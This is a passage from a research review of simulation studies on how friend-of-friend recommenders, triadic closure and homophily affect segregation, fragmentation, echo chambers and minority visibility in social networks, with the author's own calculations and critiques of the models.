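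The calculation also assumes that the groups are equal in size, equally well connected and equally choosy, that the recommender picks at random among friends of friends, and that the network has no clustering beyond what the groups produce. The assumption about dropped ties matters most. If people are twice as likely to drop any given contact from the other group as one from their own, the threshold halves. At h = 0.8 it would be 0.94, so segregation would increase even if people accepted every suggestion. Since people block opponents more readily than allies, the true thresholds are probably lower than those in the table.

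### The case for amplification

In *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks*, Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues (2018) studied the same process, except that only a share c of new candidates come through friends and the rest are random strangers. A person accepts a candidate from their own group with probability s and one from the other group with probability 1 − s. After accepting, they drop an existing tie at random. An s of 0.5 means no preference, and 0.75 means a three-to-one preference for a person's own group.

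Asikainen and colleagues found that when all candidates come through friends, complete separation becomes stable at s = 2/3, which is an acceptance ratio of exactly 2, the upper limit in the calculation above. Mixing in some strangers prevents complete separation but can still leave a network highly segregated. With a three-to-one preference, their equations give h values of 0.75 if nobody meets through friends, 0.82 if half of the candidates come through friends, and 0.95 if 90% do. Closure therefore amplifies the preference. They describe a cycle in which people's choices narrow their opportunities, and the narrower opportunities then shape their choices.

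They also found that two groups of equal size don't always stay balanced. With 90% closure and s between 0.56 and 0.70, one group becomes a core that attracts ties from everyone, while the other becomes a periphery that connects largely to the core. Chance can decide which group becomes the core. Homophily grows within a few replacements per tie, but the core takes hundreds to form, so a real network could be partway through this process for a long time.

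For some values of c and s, the network has more than one stable state, and the one it reaches depends on how it started. A segregated network may then stay segregated even after people become less choosy. Asikainen and colleagues conclude that interventions against segregation work best early, before the network settles. For many other values of c and s, the network reaches the same state from any starting point.

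Amplification also makes it hard to infer people's preferences from a finished network. Asikainen and colleagues examined links between American political blogs in 2005, about 90% of which stayed within one party. If bloggers had found one another at random, this would require an s of 0.91, or a ten-to-one preference for their own party. If they had found one another only through existing links, an s of about 0.665, or two to one, would be enough. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because the share of links formed through closure can't be read directly from the data.

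The estimates assume that the network has settled and that nothing else affects it. They are also uninformative when closure is high, since any s close to two thirds produces extreme segregation. In Facebook data from 2005, 87% of ties in Harvard's two largest class years connected students in the same year, compared with 92% and 96% at Amherst College, yet the closure-only estimates of s for both colleges are between 0.66 and 0.67.

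### Are people as choosy about friends of friends?

Abebe and colleagues objected that Asikainen's group had built homophily into closure, because people in the model are just as biased when a friend introduces them as when they meet a stranger. They kept the rest of the model but made people accept friends of friends from either group equally often. More closure then increased the share of cross-group ties whenever people preferred their own group among strangers. With closure alone, the groups mixed completely unless they started with no ties between them, in which case they never mixed. Even when people rejected every stranger from the other group, enough closure preserved some cross-group ties.

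This reply shows that closure need not amplify homophily, but its comparison overstates how much closure itself increases mixing. In the revised model, when people meet more often through friends, they also have fewer occasions to express a preference. Some of the extra mixing comes from people becoming less choosy and would occur however they met.

Both results follow from their assumptions, which differ mostly in how strongly people prefer their own group among friends of friends. If h is 0.8 and people favour their own group by three to one among strangers, introductions through friends mix the network more than encounters with strangers do when the preference among friends of friends is below about 1.4 to one. Between 1.4 and 1.9, they mix it less than encounters with strangers would but still reduce existing segregation. Above 1.9, they increase segregation.

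There is little evidence on this number. Abebe and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kossinets and Watts in support of unbiased closure. A 2009 study by the same pair found that homophily weakens as people get closer in the network but does not disappear, which would put the real preference somewhere between the two models. The experiment by Mosleh and colleagues on mutual contacts provides only indirect evidence. If a visible shared contact raised the follow-back rates for allies and opponents in equal proportion, the ratio between those rates would not change. A shared contact would bring the groups together only if it reassured people more about opponents than about allies.

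### Closure in models where ties last

In *Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily*, Bachmann, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) tested biased and unbiased closure in one model. Their simulated networks grow to 5,000 people, 20% of whom belong to a minority. Each newcomer makes three ties. The first can be with anyone in the network, and each of the other two is limited, with a probability the researchers vary, to friends of friends. In some versions, newcomers also prefer people who already have many contacts (preferential attachment).

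The researchers measured segregation with the EI index, which is the number of cross-group ties minus the number of same-group ties, divided by the total. It runs from −1 for complete segregation to +1 when every tie is between groups. With a 20% minority and no group preferences, the index is −0.36, because random ties would join people from the same group 68% of the time.

When newcomers chose among friends of friends without regard to group, more closure moved a segregated network towards that neutral value, as Abebe and colleagues would predict. When newcomers preferred their own group as strongly among friends of friends as among everyone else, the index stayed flat as the probability of closure rose from 0 to 1. The work of Asikainen and colleagues would suggest more segregation in that case.

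Bachmann and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. They rule out preferential attachment as the cause, since the result was the same without it. Their model differs from that of Asikainen and colleagues in at least two other ways that could matter. Nobody drops a tie, so segregation can't build up through repeated replacement. Newcomers also can't refuse everyone on offer, so a strong preference has little effect when the pool is small. If Cleo's friends are all opponents of the newcomer, the newcomer must still choose one of them. In the rewiring model, the same person would usually decline and wait for a better suggestion.

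Another model of a growing network supports this conclusion. In *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities*, Sajjadi, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi (2024) simulated networks with a known preference for similar people, then tried to recover that preference from the finished network. In homophilic networks, even strong closure barely changed the estimate. Amplification thus seems to depend on people replacing ties as well as on biased choices. Social media probably lies between growing models and models where people replace ties, because accounts accumulate follows for years while their users' attention moves from one contact to another.

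Bachmann and colleagues also fitted their model to decades of collaborations among physicists and computer scientists, and to citations between physics papers, with gender as the group. The version with biased closure fitted best in every dataset and decade, which counts against the assumption that people ignore group when they connect with friends of friends. But the estimated preference was only moderate, and scientists may sort themselves by gender less than partisans sort themselves by politics.

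They suggest that, in networks like these, friend-of-friend recommendations that ignore both group and popularity could reduce inequality between and within groups. Recommendations biased by homophily could slightly reduce the gap between groups but increase inequality within them, because well-connected people appear more often among other people's friends.

### Ranking by shared contacts

All of these models pick a friend of a friend more or less at random. A recommender that instead ranks candidates by their number of shared contacts favours people who, in a homophilic network, are more likely to belong to the user's own group. In the same block model with two equal groups and h = 0.8, two members of the same group share on average 2.125 times as many contacts as two members of different groups. If most pairs share no contacts, each additional shared contact multiplies the odds that a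 candidate belongs to the user's group by this factor.

| Contacts shared with the candidate | Chance of same group, h = 0.65 | Chance of same group, h = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

In the more homophilic network, suggesting people with two shared contacts is enough to increase segregation, even if users accept suggestions from both groups equally often. In the other network, whose homophily is close to Twitter's, it takes four shared contacts. The same ranking rule can therefore reduce segregation in a moderately divided network and increase it in a highly divided one. These figures are also this report's own calculations, and they account only for group membership, ignoring other reasons people share contacts, such as a common employer or home town. If a workplace is politically mixed, several shared contacts may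 only mean that two people are colleagues.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) simulated the repeated use of five recommenders on networks with a majority and a minority, both of which began with a homophily setting of 0.8. Personalised PageRank, Twitter's "Who to follow" method and a two-step recommender all added ties within the majority. Collaborative filtering, which relies on users with similar contacts, and a learned method called node2vec kept increasing the share of ties within groups. The starting networks had homophily and a few very popular accounts but no built-in triadic closure (the tendency of friends of friends to connect), so high clustering was not needed for recommendations to increase segregation.

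## Does friend-of-friend rewiring break a clustered network apart?

In the models of segregation, people never change their opinions, so Ada keeps supporting the bypass as ties change around her. At most, the two camps lose all their ties to each other. In an adaptive voter model, one of two people who disagree may also persuade the other. Physicists had been studying such models for about twenty years when Veider and colleagues used one.

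### A race between persuasion and new ties

*Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions* (Holme and Newman, 2006) describes what may be the simplest version. Each step picks one person at random, say Dan. With probability φ, the rewiring rate, Dan replaces one of his contacts with a random person who shares his opinion. Otherwise he copies the opinion of one of his contacts. Dan might replace Eve with Ada, or Eve might turn him against the bypass, in which case his tie to Cleo becomes the one that joins people who disagree. The steps repeat until no tie joins two people who disagree.

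They simulated 3,200 people with an average of four ties each and 320 possible opinions, so about ten people held each opinion at the start. Their example of a subject with so many positions was religious belief. If φ is 1, nobody changes opinion, and the network ends as a few hundred groups of about ten people, each made up of the original holders of one opinion. If φ is 0, no ties move, and nearly everyone ends up with the same opinion.

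A threshold lies between these extremes, at a rewiring rate of about 0.46. Below it, one large community forms and most people come to agree, while above it only small communities remain. Holme and Newman located the threshold by simulating networks of several sizes, with 10,000 runs for each setting, and finding the rate at which the rescaled results for all sizes coincided. Its value depends on how many ties people have and how many people share each opinion.

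Rewiring also settles a network much faster than persuasion does. The number of steps each person needs grows with the logarithm of the network's size when people only move ties, but in proportion to its size when they only copy opinions. A small change in how people behave can therefore determine whether a large network near the threshold ends in agreement or splits into disconnected groups.

With two opinions, as in the bypass dispute, the pieces are larger. The 2007 paper *Generic Absorbing Transition in Coevolution Dynamics* put the threshold for this case at about 0.38, using a rule in which people act only on ties to someone who disagrees. The network stays in one piece below the threshold and splits above it into two parts of roughly equal size, one for each opinion.

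All these models let people find like-minded strangers anywhere in the network. A friend-of-friend recommender offers a much narrower choice.

### When the new contact is a friend of a friend

Malik, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Transitivity reinforcement in the coevolving voter model*, simulated 100,000 people with two opinions and an average of four ties each. At each step they picked a tie between two people who disagreed, and either one person adopted the other's opinion or one of them dropped the tie and found a new contact. The new contact was a friend of a friend with probability γ, and otherwise anyone in the network. The new contact did not have to agree with them in either case.

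They fitted the threshold with the formula 0.72^(e^(0.75γ)), which fit well except when nearly all new contacts were friends of friends. They also estimated the final network's clustering coefficient as 3γ/(3k − 2), where k is the average number of ties. The figures below come from applying both formulas to their network.

| Share of new contacts who are friends of friends | Rewiring rate at which the network splits | Clustering at the end |
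|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

The threshold in the first row is much higher than 0.38, probably because about half of all random strangers are opponents, so replacing a tie often swaps one disagreement for another. Rewiring to friends of friends lowers the threshold, likely because they agree more often than strangers do once a network has begun to sort by opinion, so each replacement removes more disagreement.

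The last column matters for claims about pre-existing clustering because these networks began with almost no triangles, and the rewiring rule produced their clustering. Earlier recommendations may have done the same on real platforms.

The friend-of-friend rule lowered the threshold but left the kind of split mostly unchanged. Above the threshold, the largest part still contained about half the people.

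### How people end up with no ties at all

The result differs when people can link only to friends of friends. Suppose a ninth person, Ivy, wants the bypass and knows only Hugo, who opposes it. Hugo drops her and links to Eve, a friend of his friend Finn. Ivy now has no contacts, so friend-of-friend suggestions can't reach her, just as they couldn't rejoin the two parts of the original network after Dan's choice split it. If people could link to any like-minded stranger, Ada might link to Ivy at the next step.

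Klimek, Diakonova and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamical origins of the community structure of multi-layer societies*, pointed out that the number of isolated people can therefore never fall. In simulations of 500 people with two opinions, the network still usually ended in agreement below the threshold and in two halves above it. But when nearly all new contacts were friends of friends, many single people and isolated pairs also broke off, most of all at the threshold, an outcome physicists call shattered fragmentation.

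The number of people who break off seems to depend on how long the dispute lasts. Networks near the threshold take longest to settle, so people have more chances to lose their last contact. The same reasoning probably explains another result, in which people belonged to two networks and held the same opinion in both. When ties changed in the first network but stayed fixed in the second, the first lost people one by one instead of splitting in two. Opinions kept changing through the fixed network, and each change created new disagreements in the first. People with stable family ties and changing online ties may be in a similar position.

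Klimek and colleagues compared the two-network version of the model with data from Pardus, an online game where players befriend, message and trade with one another. Friendships rarely changed, with a measured rewiring rate of 0.004, compared with 0.27 for trade and 0.35 for messages. The friendship network had a few very large communities, while communities in the other two networks typically had around 50 people, and the model reproduced both patterns. This is good evidence that ties which change at different speeds produce different communities. It is weaker evidence of fragmentation, because a community is only a dense region and may have many ties to the rest of the network. The model also treated "opinion" as a hidden inclination to cooperate, which nobody had measured.

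How readily people react to disagreement matters too. In *Coevolving nonlinear voter model with triadic closure* (Raducha, Min and San Miguel, 2018), a person acts with a probability equal to the share of their contacts who disagree, raised to the power q. Someone who disagrees with one of their eight contacts has a 12.5% chance of acting if q is 1, about 35% if q is 0.5, and under 2% if q is 2. When people act, they either adopt the opinion of a contact who disagrees or replace that contact with a like-minded friend of a friend.

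In networks of 5,000 people with an average of eight ties, the outcome below the threshold depended on q. If q was above 1, everyone ended up in one network with one opinion. If q was below 1, more than half of the people became isolated, and the rest stayed in a single cluster where both opinions persisted. The time this cluster would take to settle grew exponentially with the number of people, so a large one would in effect never settle. Neither the isolation nor the high clustering appeared when people could link to like-minded strangers anywhere. Above the threshold, the network split into two halves regardless of q.

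Raducha and colleagues suggest that local rewiring might explain why real social networks contain many isolated parts. However, this result depends on people having no other way to meet. When Malik and colleagues let people without a suitable friend of a friend link to someone at random, and mixed in some random contacts, the network mostly split into two halves. The companies' descriptions of their own systems are closer to this second case, since suggestions also come from uploaded address books, locations and popular accounts.

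### The 2026 comparison

To isolate the recommender's effect, Veider and colleagues simulated 100 people, each with one of two opinions and about four ties, and ran every setting 500 times. When a person replaced a tie, the new contact could be any like-minded person in the network in one version, but had to be a like-minded friend of a friend in the other. They treat the second version as a stand-in for "People you may know".

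They also used three kinds of starting network. In a random network, any two people are equally likely to have a tie. In a scale-free network, a few people have very many ties. In a small-world network, people are arranged in a ring and tied to their nearest neighbours, except that some ties lead to random people elsewhere. Only the small-world network has high clustering.

When people could link to any like-minded person, the network split in two once the rewiring rate was high enough, as in the older models. When they could link only to friends of friends, the network broke into many small parts and left many people isolated. The typical part held about 8% of the people in the small-world network, compared with 18% and 37% in the other two networks.

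Friend-of-friend rewiring also made the network break apart more gradually. When people could link to any like-minded person, the largest connected part stayed nearly whole until rewiring passed a clear threshold, which rose with the number of ties per person. When new links went to friends of friends, the largest part shrank steadily as rewiring increased, so small groups broke away at rates that would not have split the network under the other rule. Friend-of-friend rewiring also distributed ties more unequally in all three networks, leaving more people with very many contacts.

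These findings fit the earlier work well, particularly the shattering that Klimek's group found near the threshold. Veider and colleagues add a comparison across starting networks, from which they conclude that existing clustering and homophily can act as a "precursor for algorithmic fragmentation". The evidence for the role of clustering differs greatly in strength from the evidence for the role of homophily.

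### Is clustering the reason?

In theory, the starting network should matter more under friend-of-friend rewiring than when people can link to anyone who agrees with them. When people can link to anyone, their new ties spread across the network, and its original triangles soon disappear. Friend-of-friend rewiring creates triangles and keeps ties local, so some of the original structure survives.

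Research on the older models is broadly consistent with this, though it covers other features of the starting point. According to a review, *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007), the transition Holme and Newman found depends on the initial state of the system. But in the two-opinion simulations in *The Evolving Voter Model on Thick Graphs* (2015), the threshold was the same whether 50% or 5% of people began with the minority opinion, provided that people rewired to the like-minded. The threshold did vary when people rewired to random others. In *Fitting In and Breaking Up* (2019), Kureh and Porter began with two communities that each held one opinion. The standard model ended with much the same shares of each opinion as it did from a random start, but a version in which people first consider all their contacts was far more sensitive to the starting point. Kureh and Porter compared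 the final opinions, not the number of parts, so this is only indirect evidence about fragmentation.

The most direct test of clustering, Malik and Mucha's *Role of social environment and social clustering in spread of opinions* (2013), predates the claim it bears on. They simulated 1,000 people with 100 opinions and four ties each. Each person's chance of accepting an opinion depended on whose it was. Someone who failed to persuade a contact dropped the tie and linked to the nearest receptive person, usually a friend of a friend. If no such person existed, they linked to anyone who agreed with them.

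The simulation was set up so that most people readily accepted one another's opinions. When it started from a random network with almost no clustering, it ended with one large connected part that shared one opinion. Under the same rules, a network that started with the highest possible clustering broke into small parts whose members agreed with one another. The break came late in the process, when few ties between people who disagreed remained, and the largest part then shrank abruptly.

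This supports the claim that clustering makes a network easier to break apart. But Malik and Mucha always used local rewiring, so their result does not show whether a clustered network would also have broken up if people had linked to like-minded strangers. They also report that the outcome depends on network size in a weak and complicated way. The usual method of building a highly clustered network changes other properties of the network too.

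The same problem affects the 2026 comparison. A small-world network differs from a random one in clustering, but also in how far apart people are and how evenly ties are distributed. In a ring of 100 people with four ties each, before any ties are redirected, the average distance between two people is about 13 steps. In a random network with as many people and ties, it is between three and four.

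The table below illustrates how much the ring itself might matter. In the first row, everyone knows the people one and two places away on either side, the usual starting point for a small-world network. In the second, everyone knows the people one and three places away on either side, which leaves no triangles. The last column shows how many ties would have to be removed to cut eight people off from everyone else. These eight people sit side by side in the rings, but can be any eight in the random network.

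| 100 people with four ties each | Clustering | Friends of friends per person | Ties joining eight people to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, one and two places away | 0.50 | 4 | 6 |
| Ring, one and three places away | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Random network (four ties on average) | 0.04 | about 14 | about 30 |

The ring without triangles is almost as easy to break as the ring with them. Cutting six or eight ties can separate a block of eight people from either ring, while in a random network it would take about 30. Most of the weakness therefore comes from everyone's contacts being nearby, and the rest from contacts knowing one another. Redirecting some ties at random, as the small-world method does, makes the rings harder to break, so the gap between the rings and a random network was smaller in the simulations than these counts suggest.

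Clustering probably has some effect of its own, by changing how many new contacts a person can choose from. In the first ring, a person has only four friends of friends. If opinions are random, two of the four agree with that person on average, and about one time in 16 none does. With 14 candidates, at least one almost always agrees.

A cleaner test would start from one network and swap the ends of its ties to raise or lower clustering without changing how many contacts each person has. The number of ties would then be equal, though distances would still need to be checked. Real friendships are local in both senses, because people who live or work near each other also tend to know each other's friends. Which feature is responsible may matter little to a platform, but it matters a good deal for the claim that clustering is a precursor.

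### Was there any homophily to begin with?

The other half of the conclusion has a simpler problem, which is that the starting networks had no homophily. Veider and colleagues assigned opinions at random, so with 100 people evenly divided, a person's contact agrees with them about 49% of the time, as expected by chance. Homophily enters only through the rewiring rule, which has a setting for how strongly new ties favour the like-minded. The simulations can therefore show what happens when people prefer their own side, but not what happens when a recommender is introduced into a network that is already sorted by opinion, as American Twitter was.

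Even the effect of the preference is less clear than the conclusion suggests. An appendix compares preference strengths of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in small-world networks. When people only replaced ties and never changed their minds, a weaker preference led to fewer echo chambers. When people did both, the number of echo chambers was roughly the same at all three strengths. The claim that homophily makes matters worse therefore rests mostly on simulations without opinion change, which is one of the model's two processes.

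In 2–3% of runs with four ties per person, pure friend-of-friend rewiring never reached an end state, because people who disagreed were in a small separate part of the network with no like-minded friend of a friend to connect to. With two ties per person, this happened in 8–9% of runs.

The paper is also inconsistent about polarisation. It measures magnetization, the absolute value of the average opinion when one side counts as +1 and the other as −1. Magnetization is 0 when the population is evenly divided and 1 when everyone agrees. According to the conclusion, friend-of-friend rewiring raises magnetization, which corresponds to more polarisation, but according to the results section, it lowers magnetization.

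The results section is easier to believe, because if a network breaks up sooner, each opinion survives in its own parts, so the final population should be more evenly divided and magnetization lower. Lower magnetization means more polarisation under the standard deviation measure that Dantas Franco and colleagues use. An even split gives a standard deviation of 1, while an 80–20 split has a magnetization of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. But with only two possible opinions, nobody can become more extreme, so the model can show whether one side disappears but not whether people's views move apart.

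The choice of comparison also limits the claim about algorithms. Linking to any like-minded person in the network is closer to the idealised recommender that Cinus and colleagues simulated, which matches people by opinion alone, than to what people do without a recommender. And since people also meet friends of friends without a recommender, some of what Veider and colleagues attribute to the algorithm would happen anyway. Dantas Franco and colleagues, in contrast, treat shared contacts as something that might offset matching by opinion.

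### From 100 people to a platform

Networks of 100 people are small for studying a threshold, since chance alone can cut off a group of eight. The size also makes the main result hard to extrapolate. If the typical part in a clustered network stayed at 8% of the population, a platform with a hundred million users would split into about a dozen groups of several million people. If it stayed at eight people, the platform would split into millions of tiny groups. Simulations at a single size cannot distinguish these outcomes. The larger simulations with two opinions mostly produced two halves, with or without isolated people, but they all started from random networks.

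Veider and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate the model to data. They suggest modelling measured networks, one-way follows like those on X, people who never change their minds, and networks that gain and lose members.

Calibration would probably reveal a more basic problem with these models. People change whom they follow far more often than they change party, so taken literally, the models would put most American Twitter users above every threshold described here. Twitter's follower network should then have split completely by party, however people found new accounts, but the voter-file data showed only mild sorting. Users evidently tolerate many disagreements without unfollowing anyone. A model in which every disagreement must end in persuasion or a lost tie will therefore overstate how easily a network breaks, with or without a recommender.

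## What changes when the starting homophily and community structure are varied?

Veider and colleagues assigned opinions at random, so their simulated networks were not sorted by opinion at the start. Cinus and colleagues instead generated networks with a chosen level of initial division, applied people recommenders to them, and compared the results with runs that had no recommender. Their study remains the closest thing to a direct test of whether existing structure makes it easier for a recommender to divide a network.

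### Two settings

Each network has 400 people and about 5,500 ties, or nearly 14 per person. The ties have a direction, like follows on X. Cinus and colleagues generated the networks by extending the LFR model, a standard method that gives a few people very many ties and produces communities of unequal size. Their extension adds opinions from 0 to 1.

The setting η controls those opinions. Each community draws an opinion at random, and each member either adopts it, with probability η, or draws a personal opinion. Suppose the bypass dispute spreads to ten villages of 40 people. If η is 0.8, about 32 people in each village adopt the village's opinion and the other eight draw their own. Cinus and colleagues call η initial homophily, but alignment is a better name because η controls agreement within communities, while h measures agreement between people who share a tie.

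The other setting, μ, controls separation, the share of ties that stay inside communities. At a separation of 0.9, villagers mostly follow people from their own village. At 0.1, with ten villages of equal size, they follow fellow villagers no more often than they would by chance.

Cinus and colleagues ran the directed Jaccard index, personalised PageRank, SALSA and their idealised matching by opinion on these networks, keeping the number of ties constant.

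People also influence one another as the ties change. In the bounded confidence model, they move towards a contact's opinion only if it is within a set distance of their own. If that distance is 0.2, someone at 0.5 will move towards a contact at 0.6 and ignore one at 0.8. In what Cinus and colleagues call the epistemological model, people revise their beliefs using evidence that their contacts share. The main findings held under both models. The researchers used 500 runs and checked whether the differences from runs without a recommender were larger than chance would produce.

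### How they measured echo chambers

The neighbour correlation index is the correlation between each person's opinion and the average opinion of that person's contacts. In the original network of eight people it is 0.87, because only Dan and Eve have a contact who disagrees with them. The index rises to 1 if Dan replaces Eve with Ben and falls to 0.64 if he replaces Cleo with Finn, although both replacements split the network in two.

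The random walk controversy score uses only ties. It requires a network divided into two sides, A and B, and imagines walkers who start at random people and follow ties until they reach a very well-connected person. The score is

P_AA × P_BB − P_AB × P_BA,

where P_AB is the chance that a walker who finished on side B started on side A. A score near 1 means that walkers hardly ever change sides, and a score near 0 means that their starting side makes little difference.

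In the network of eight, Cleo and Finn have the most contacts, so the walks end at one of them. Walks from Ada or Ben always end at Cleo, while walks from Dan end at Cleo two-thirds of the time and at Finn otherwise. A walk that starts at Cleo ends immediately. Overall, 11/12 of the walks that start on Cleo's side end there. The same is true of the other side, so the score is (11/12)² − (1/12)², or 0.83.

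Cinus and colleagues treat the controversy score as a measure of polarisation, but in this report's terms it measures segregation, because it is calculated without anyone's opinions. The neighbour correlation index doesn't measure polarisation either, since it stays at 0.87 even if the two camps' opinions move from ±0.5 to ±0.9. With these scores, the study can show that people end up among others who agree with them, but not whether opinions move apart.

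### Where the recommender mattered

Recommendations increased echo chambers when alignment was above 0.5 and separation was below 0.3. In networks that were already separated, the effect vanished or reversed. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) summarises the study in the same way, and adds that the effect also vanished or reversed when the initial network was heterophilic, meaning that people tended to connect with those unlike themselves.

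This result supports only part of the claim that existing structure is a precursor of algorithmic division. Agreement within communities increased the recommender's effect, but existing separation between communities reduced it.

The effect was also small. In the favourable case, personalised PageRank alone raised the neighbour correlation index by 0.02 to 0.08. When people also dropped ties on the basis of opinion, the index rose by 0.42 to 0.76, at least five times as much. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so a rise of 0.76 means that the index was at most 0.24 in the network used for comparison. It therefore had room to rise much further than the recommender alone raised it.

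As in the arithmetic on segregation, which contacts people drop matters a lot. This limits how much we can blame the recommender, because Facebook can suggest Ben to Dan, but Dan decides whether to stop talking to Eve.

The study cannot test whether recommendations split the network into disconnected parts, because Cinus and colleagues capped the number of recommendations before that could happen. The cap was reasonable for studying echo chambers, since a correlation between neighbours is hard to interpret when people have no neighbours. But it may have kept the measured effects small, and it is unclear from these runs whether the favourable networks would have broken apart sooner than the others.

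### How like-minded were the initial ties?

In the networks that favoured the recommenders' effects, people within a community agreed with one another, but most of their ties led out of it. These networks were unlike Twitter's, where ties already favour people who agree, although the finding that recommenders need "considerable initial homophily" seems to suggest a network of that kind.

In the generator, two people with a tie share a community opinion only if the tie lies within a community and both of them adopted its opinion. The probability of this is s × a², where s is the separation and a is the alignment. Otherwise, their opinions are drawn independently at random.

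Two people count as like-minded here if their opinions are within 0.2 of each other. Two people with randomly drawn opinions are like-minded 36% of the time, so the share of like-minded ties at the start is about s × a² + 0.36 × (1 − s × a²). The last column of the table below gives this share for a network in which every tie lies within a community.

| Alignment | Separation | Like-minded ties at the start | Like-minded ties if all were within communities |
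|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

In the favourable region, the share of like-minded ties was not far above the 0.36 expected by chance. Even if every member adopted their community's opinion, a separation of 0.3 would raise the share only to 0.55. The recommender had its effect in networks with low homophily, as measured by h, provided that people who agreed were in the same community.

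The table also suggests why the effect appeared where it did. A recommender that moves ties into communities can make a network more like-minded only if members of each community agree and most ties still lie outside communities. With alignment at 0.8, the gap to close is 0.29 when separation is 0.3 and 0.04 when it is 0.9. With alignment at 0.2, there is almost no gap to close at any separation, because a villager's neighbours agree with one another only slightly more than strangers do.

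This cannot be the whole explanation, because it requires a recommender that looks only at ties to find the communities. In ten villages of equal size with a separation of 0.1, shared contacts don't indicate whether two people come from the same village. Any increase in echo chambers there would need another cause. Perhaps the recommender closes triangles, and the people in them then persuade one another. Cinus and colleagues let opinions and ties change together, so their index combines sorting and persuasion.

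A platform's h is not enough to determine which region it belongs to. The expected correlation between the opinions of two connected people is s × a² in these networks, and 2h − 1 in a network with two equal camps. Twitter's h of 0.62 to 0.68 therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.24 to 0.36. Complete alignment with a separation of 0.3 gives a correlation of 0.30, at the edge of the region where the recommender had an effect, while an alignment of 0.6 with a separation of 0.8 gives 0.29, in the region where the recommender had no effect. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to find Twitter's communities and measure agreement within each one.

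### Why divided networks changed so little

The simplest explanation for the negligible effect in divided networks is saturation. If all of Ada's contacts already support the bypass, a recommender cannot give her a more uniform set of contacts, however biased it is.

The arithmetic on friends of friends offers a reason why the effect sometimes reversed, which saturation does not explain. Recommending friends of friends at random slightly weakens a division, while ranking them by shared contacts can strengthen it. The near-zero effects may occur because these two tendencies roughly cancel out.

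A negligible effect also means that the recommender did not reduce the existing division. Links to random strangers usually would have, but recommenders based on shared contacts rarely suggest them, so these recommenders can preserve a division they did not create.

Whether a recommender's effect counts as harmful again depends on the comparison. The 2024 survey describes another simulation, in which people interpreted what they saw in favour of their existing views. When this bias was strong, every kind of recommender increased polarisation less than the bias alone did in a fixed population. The survey's explanation is that recommendations often introduced people to more varied contacts than they would have chosen themselves.

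### What initial homophily does to minorities

A related group of studies keeps people's group membership fixed, as the models of segregation did, but measures how often members of a minority appear in recommendations or among the most prominent accounts. Such visibility is separate from segregation, since a minority can become more prominent while its ties to the majority disappear.

Fabbri, Bonchi and colleagues, in *The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities* (2020), examined a single round of recommendations and found that homophily helped drive changes in visibility. Because a single round cannot show how accepted suggestions affect later ones, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues simulated 20 rounds in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (2021).

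The researchers started with a sample of 500,000 users of Tuenti, a once-popular Spanish social network. Each of its 2.8 million ties records one user posting on another's wall. They split the users into two groups at age 16, with a minority of 30%. They then changed some users' group labels and redirected some ties to create four more networks with different minority sizes and levels of homophily.

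In each round, a fifth of the users received three suggestions, all friends of friends, and accepted one on average. Over 20 rounds, this added about four ties per user to a network that started with fewer than six per user. Nobody dropped a tie, so the network could not fragment.

Fabbri and colleagues measured exposure, the share of all suggestions that pointed to minority members. Homophilic minorities gained exposure over time, while a heterophilic minority lost a little and received a smaller share of suggestions than its share of the population. The gains were largest with SALSA and a form of collaborative filtering, which infers what users have in common from the overall pattern of ties. They were much smaller with Adamic–Adar and random friend-of-friend suggestions. The minority's homophily affected how fast its exposure grew, and its size affected how large the effect became.

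### Five recommenders and a tipping point

*Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022), the five-recommender study reprinted in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, varied homophily more systematically. It used networks of 1,000 people with a 30% minority and set each group's homophily separately, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A setting of 0.5 means no preference. At 0.8, people would follow their own group four times as often as the other if the two groups were equally large and popular.

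In each of 30 rounds, everyone accepted the top suggestion and dropped a random tie. People followed about 30 accounts on average, so this replaced more than half of a typical person's ties. The researchers measured visibility as the minority's share of the top 10% of accounts by PageRank, a score that favours accounts followed by other prominent accounts.

A modest difference in initial homophily determined which group benefited from personalised PageRank, Twitter's "Who to follow" method and a two-step recommender. When homophily was 0.8 for both groups, all three strengthened ties towards the majority, and the minority lost visibility. When it was 0.7 for the majority and 0.9 for the minority, the effect reversed and the minority gained visibility.

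Simple arithmetic reproduces most of these results. If everyone follows the same number of accounts and accounts within each group are equally popular, the initial settings determine the minority's share of follows and the share of recommendations it would get if the recommender suggested friends of friends at random. If the second share is larger, the minority should gain.

| Initial network | Minority's size | Follows going to the minority | Friend-of-friend suggestions going to the minority | Result in the simulation |
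|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabbri and colleagues: minority with 50% of its ties internal | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | Exposure rose |
| Fabbri and colleagues: minority with 95% of its ties internal | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.79 | Exposure rose |
| Fabbri and colleagues: both groups with 90% of their ties internal | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 | Exposure rose |
| Fabbri and colleagues: minority with 5% of its ties internal | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 | Exposure fell slightly |
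| Ferrara and colleagues: both groups at 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.23 | Visibility fell |
| Ferrara and colleagues: majority at 0.7, minority at 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | Visibility rose |
| Ferrara and colleagues: majority at 0.2, minority at 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.63 | No change |
| Ferrara and colleagues: both groups at 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.38 | Visibility fell |

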